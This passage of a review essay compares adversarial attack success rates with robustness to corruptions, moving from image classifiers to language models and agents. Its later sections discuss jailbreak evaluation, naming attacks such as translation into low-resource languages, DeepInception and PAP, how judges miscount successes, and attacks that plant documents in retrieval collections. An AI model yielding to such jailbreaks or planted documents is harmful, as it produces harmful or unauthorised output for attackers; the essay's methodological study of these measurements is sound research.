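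Superposition did predict what the attacks looked like. With two dimensions, the shifts an attack caused in the scores of uninvolved classes correlated at 0.89 with the overlap between the class directions, compared with 0.16 for ten dimensions. For instance, a perturbation meant to turn a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The arrangement of features therefore predicts which way an attack will push, which is different from how often it succeeds.

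Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The results on small networks support this claim well. On CIFAR-10, superposition may be one of several causes, and another may be enough on its own for most successful attacks at 2/255.

### Counting features in trained networks

If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They measured superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list.

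They then work out what share $p_i$ of the total activation each feature has, and compute the number of effective features from the entropy of these shares:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Four features with equal shares count as four. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6, because the network uses three of them only a little. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In a layer of two neurons, it would be 2 for the equal shares and about 1.3 for the unequal ones.

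Adversarial training sometimes increased the number of effective features and sometimes reduced it. In networks that distinguished only two classes of handwritten digits or clothing, the number as much as doubled. With all ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Very narrow networks lost features, while wide ones gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the last layers increased up to fourfold.

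Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes more robust by adding features, while one without it must lose some. This contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis, since a network can become more robust while its superposition increases. They don't claim to have established what causes what. They also recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because the feature count depends on how the autoencoder is trained.

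The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Stevinson and colleagues emphasize that the amount of compression doesn't determine an attack, because two networks with equally narrow layers can arrange their features differently. Adversarial training could therefore add features while reducing the overlap between those that matter for the decision. Counting effective features wouldn't reveal this reduction. Measuring both the count and the overlaps in the same adversarially trained networks could test this explanation.

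Bereska and colleagues compare networks with different amounts of adversarial training, so their results concern attacks rather than corruptions. If the number of effective features can either rise or fall as a network becomes harder to attack, it isn't a good general predictor of attack success rate.

### Similarity to the visual cortex

People cope well with noise and blur and don't notice most adversarial perturbations, so researchers have also asked whether networks that resemble the brain are more robust. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared networks with recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Networks with a layer that better matched the recordings were more robust to adversarial attacks.

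As a follow-up, they replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex. They reported a gain of 18 percentage points over the original networks on a benchmark that combines white-box attacks and common corruptions.

A combined benchmark is poor evidence of whether similarity to the visual cortex predicts both measures. If attacks and corruptions each count for half, a gain of 18 points could mean 18 on each, or 36 on attacks and none on corruptions. The cortex model also differs from an ordinary first layer in several ways, including its fixed filters and the random noise it adds to its output, as real neurons do. Noise inside a network could improve robustness even if the network didn't resemble a brain. Dapello and colleagues started from a correlation with robustness to attacks, which doesn't on its own show that networks more like the visual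 cortex handle fog or blur better.

### When does a property track a measure?

Gradients and internal features can predict the two measures only if both measures vary between the networks being compared. Suppose a strong attack leaves a group of networks with true accuracies of about 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. On 1,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.22 points, so more than half of the variation in the measured values is chance. Even a property that predicted the true accuracies perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.67 with the measured ones. A smaller perturbation budget avoids this problem. Researchers can also use the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which can still differ between networks whose accuracy at a fixed budget is zero.

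Clean accuracy needs to be held constant, and dividing by it may not be enough, because retention itself rises with clean accuracy in Ho and colleagues' data. Including clean accuracy in the fit, or comparing networks with similar clean accuracy, would be better. Stevinson and colleagues already have suitable networks, ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 with the same bottlenecks. Their clean accuracy fell only from 97.2% with ten dimensions to 94.5% with two, while the average overlap between class directions rose from 0.12 to 0.60. Measuring ASR and corruption accuracy on these networks would be a much cleaner test than the one with transformers.

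Finally, researchers need to change the property directly and see whether the measures change too. Adversarial training isn't suitable because it changes the Jacobian, the features and clean accuracy all at once. Stevinson and colleagues mention earlier work by Gorton and Lewis showing that interventions on superposition could control a network's vulnerability, which is the right kind of evidence for attacks. The Jacobian is also easy to change, because Hoffman and colleagues developed a training penalty that directly reduces its norm. One could train the same network with several strengths of this penalty, then measure ASR at a few budgets and accuracy on each corruption separately. If ASR fell and accuracy in noise rose while accuracy in fog stayed the same, the Jacobian would predict ASR and one part of corruption accuracy. An average over 15 corruptions could easily hide this difference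 between noise and fog.

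## Do the two measures mean the same for language models and agents?

For an image classifier, attack success rate (ASR) and corruption accuracy both depend on how often the label is wrong, so a property such as the size of the Jacobian could in principle predict both. For language models, the two measures usually count different things. ASR normally counts harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for a crime, or unauthorised behaviour, such as sending a user's files to a stranger. Corruption accuracy counts correct answers to ordinary questions that contain typos or odd phrasing. For agents, which are language models that operate software, corruption accuracy counts tasks completed despite pop-ups or a broken connection.

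The perturbation and the outcome can vary separately, so there are four possible measures:

| | Wrong answer or failed task | Harmful or unauthorised behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation ignores the model | Accuracy with typos | Harmful replies to misspelt harmful requests |
| Perturbation aims at a failure | ASR against a spam filter | Jailbreak ASR |

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request that it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreak ASR and accuracy under typos differ both in how the inputs are produced and in what counts as a failure. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but answers no question correctly. Another model may understand misspelt questions perfectly and still comply with any harmful request. The formula linking ASR, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack doesn't apply to these two numbers, because they come from different sets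 of requests.

### Agents in faulty surroundings

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine corruptions to the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, an existing benchmark. Five change what the agent sees: pop-ups, a different screen resolution, marks on the screen, subtitles and overlapping windows. Two others, an accidental click and a minimized window, interrupt its work. The last two are a lost network connection and a login request.

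Their definition can be written compactly. An agent works on a task $x$ with goal $y$ in an environment $M$, which consists of states, observations (such as screenshots), possible actions, and rules for how the state changes. A corruption $c$ turns $M$ into $c(M)$ by altering the states, observations or rules, but not the actions. A reward $R$ between 0 and 1 measures whether the final state meets the goal. Corruption robustness is the average reward over the set $C$ of corruptions and the set $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary tasks:

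$$\mathbb{E}_{c \in C,\,(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}}\big[R(y \mid x, c(M))\big].$$

This has the same form as Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition for images. Adversarial robustness, which Sun and colleagues take from earlier work on agents, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y') \in \mathcal{D}'}\big[R(y' \mid x', M)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}'$ contains high-risk tasks, such as illegal acts or privacy leaks. This formula has no perturbation, no budget and no worst case. It measures how often the agent completes a harmful task, so a higher value is worse, and an agent too weak to complete anything gets a perfect score.

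The best existing agent tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of tasks without corruption. Its reported average of 18.7% includes this uncorrupted run, whereas the next table averages only the nine corruptions.

| Agent | Clean | Nine corruptions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 18.1% | 75% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 16.4% | 73% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.2% | 12.8% | 79% |
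| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 3.5% | 65% |

About three quarters of the drop in UI-TARS-1.5-7B's task completion comes from pop-ups, changed resolution and login requests, each of which reduces completion to between 10% and 12%. With the other six corruptions, it completes 21.8% of tasks on average. The login requests are a doubtful test because they can require a password that the agent doesn't know. The task may then be impossible, like labelling a photograph in which fog hides the object.

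Sun and colleagues also built an improved agent that completes 20.2% of tasks with login requests. It can report a fault and ask for a restart, so some of this gain probably comes from removing the corruption. They trained it on 128 tasks from the benchmark, so it also had practice with these corruptions. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to users' messages and to the output of software tools while keeping each task solvable.

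The agents in the table are old and weak by current standards, but stronger ones also lose accuracy. *OccuBench* (2026) tests agents on simulated professional tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of them under normal conditions and 53.9% when tools returned incomplete data without an error message. Its retention was 75%, the same as UI-TARS-1.5-7B's, but the tests are too different for this to mean much. Explicit errors such as timeouts reduced accuracy less, probably because they prompt the agent to try again.

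### Which requests are harmful?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a measured ASR as an estimate of a probability that depends on which requests the attacker cares about, what counts as success, and what the attacker may do. Two ASRs are comparable only if they accurately estimate comparable probabilities.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier evaluation of jailbreaks. Even without an attack, that evaluation had counted 31% of the requests as successes for Llama 2 7B and 52% for Vicuna 7B. One reason is that many of the requests are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they found one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven that were borderline and two that clearly would not. The earlier evaluation's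 ASR of over 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category is therefore weak evidence that these models are unsafe.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

A program can check whether an image has the right label, but deciding whether a text is harmful takes a judge. The judge can be a person, a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies with three judges. These are the ASRs for three of the attacks, averaged over the models:

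| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language model with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The first attack, which uses translation, ranks first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. The phrase search counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 selected replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

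The rubric asks for more than the absence of a refusal. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8},$$

and an attack succeeds if $z$ is above 0.5. A reply with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5, so it doesn't count. A model can therefore get a low ASR under this rubric because it writes vague answers, without being any more willing to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues haven't validated their rubric judge against human labels, so its figures may be wrong too.

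The effect of a judge's mistakes is easy to calculate for single replies. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected ASR is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. This can happen when the judge's TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first system and 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough.

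*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges with human labels. The best, JADES, matched the human labels on 92.3% of replies in one dataset and 95.2% in another. Its false positive rate on the first dataset was 5.8%, so a model that never gave a harmful answer could still have an attack success rate of about 6% on similar replies.

The second dataset has 330 replies, none of them outright refusals. People marked 73 of them (22%) as successful attacks. The precision and F1 that Mu reports imply that the JailbreakBench judge marked about 85 (26%), but only about 55 of these were real successes. The judge's ASR is close to the human figure because about 30 false successes and 18 missed ones partly cancel, but the errors may not cancel for another attack or model.

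*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Of 6,642 replies that one judge had classified as harmful, human labellers agreed on only 1,437, or 22%, even though they counted partial compliance and factually wrong instructions as harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Four other judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

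These near-chance results may not hold for replies in general, because every harmless reply in this collection had already misled a judge, and easy cases such as plain refusals are mostly missing. One of the four judges, the HarmBench classifier, agreed with people on 88.3% of replies in Mu's first dataset, which includes refusals. But difficult replies matter most for ASR, because a judge may count them as successes.

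### One success in how many attempts?

When researchers measure a language model's ASR, they usually count a request as successful if any of $k$ replies is harmful, and $k$ differs between papers. As with random perturbations of an image, repeated trials turn a small probability of failure into a large one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method had an ASR of 89% with 392 replies per request and its rival had 31% with one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies, so the comparison doesn't show that the first method is better.

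The single-reply ASR isn't enough to predict the ASR for larger $k$. A single-reply ASR of 20% stays at 20% after 49 replies if one request in five always succeeds and the others never do, but rises to almost 100% if every request succeeds 20% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in Llama 2. Making its replies more random left the single-reply ASR at about 20% over most of the range, but greatly increased the ASR for 49 replies, because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

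The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack called rewriting had an ASR of 64% with up to 25 replies, while DeepInception had 32% with one reply. When each attack could use up to five replies, rewriting had an ASR of 16% and DeepInception had 66%. This change also reduced the number of separate searches that rewriting could run, so the number of replies may not fully explain the reversal.

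Nguyen and colleagues also sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 repeatedly. With one reply per request, all three judges gave an ASR of 0%. With 100 replies, the ASR was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put it at about 42%. A single refusal is therefore poor evidence that the model will keep refusing. Because no attacker changed the requests, this experiment belongs in the upper right of the first table, although it still counts the worst of 100 replies rather than the average.

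Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly count at least one of 10,000 harmless replies to the same request as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that may draw this many replies, and finds that repeated sampling inflates ASR through false positives.

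Testing an attack in only one configuration can understate its ASR. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the share of requests broken by at least one tested configuration was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share broken by the best single configuration. AutoAttack already combines results this way for images, counting an input as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds.

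### Are larger models harder to attack?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured ASR across two families of models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In six of the seven tasks, the model sorts texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and ASR is defined exactly as it is for images.

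Without safety training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. In the Pythia family, ASR on film reviews fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters had a higher ASR than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

In the seventh task, which uses harmful requests and safety-trained models, ASR fell steadily as model size increased. Howe and colleagues count only requests that the model refused before the attack, so that an initial failure to refuse doesn't count as a successful attack. As a result, each model's ASR is based on a different set of requests. The smallest model initially refused only about 56% of requests and the largest 98%, so the smallest model's ASR leaves out the roughly 44% that it answered without any attack.

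They attribute the trend to safety training, which fits their experiments with adversarial training. On several classification tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced ASR from above 90% to below 20%, and larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given ASR. Comparisons between model sizes also depend on how one measures the attacker's effort. Models of different sizes in the Qwen2.5 family needed a similar number of attack steps, but each step takes more computation on a larger model. A larger model can therefore look more robust when the attacker's computation is fixed, but not when the number of steps is fixed.

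*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and found that size didn't predict robustness. The ranking of the models also depended on how success was judged. Because training differs between developers, the result about size doesn't contradict a steady trend within one model family.

### Are larger models better with typos?

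For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues built a program that imitates typing mistakes on the keyboards of 12 languages. At a typo rate of 10%, it adds about one mistake for every ten words. At this rate, the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, lost 9.9% of its score, the 4-billion model lost 5.7% and the 12-billion model lost 3.7%.

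Larger models therefore seem more robust relative to their clean scores. But those clean scores are much higher, and in absolute terms each of the three models lost between two and three points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that size doesn't guarantee robustness, which is fair, since even the largest models lose accuracy.

Whether larger models lose more or less accuracy can also depend on the test. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) replaced words in test questions without changing the questions' meaning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, larger models tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and the drop. On two other tests they tended to lose less (correlations of -0.47 and -0.67). A floor effect may explain part of the MMLU result, because small models that score close to chance have little accuracy to lose.

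*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy over several versions of the same prompts, which is closer to a worst-case measure than an average drop is. Among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this gap was not significantly correlated with model size (Spearman's correlation was 0.26). On a test of whether film reviews are positive, the gap was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, a model almost twice the size.

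A model with high clean accuracy can still lose many points on corrupted inputs. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognizing what a user wants. Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by almost nine times as many points as they did for Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model of the same size. Larger models are affected too. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy about as much as that of open models.

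### Both measures on the same models

No study appears to report both jailbreak ASR and accuracy under typos for the same chat models, so the separate trends with size can't show whether the two measures rank models alike. Howe and colleagues' classifiers would be a good place to start comparing them, because a failure would be a wrong label under both measures. One of their attacks appends random tokens (words or pieces of words), which resembles a corruption, but it keeps drawing new ones until the model errs or the attack reaches its limit on attempts. Its success rate therefore approximates a worst case rather than an average over noise.

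*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) offers the closest comparison, but it tested models that search a collection of documents instead of chatting. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it measured how much search quality fell when the query changed, and how often attacks that planted documents in the collection succeeded. Both figures tended to be lower for larger models, although the improvement was weaker for reordered and paraphrased queries than for surface changes such as typos.

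This is some evidence that the two measures can improve together, but all the models belong to one family. Any two quantities that improve with model size would correlate in such a group, even if neither affected the other. As with chat models, the two measures also score different outcomes, here the quality of the search results and whether planted documents get into them.
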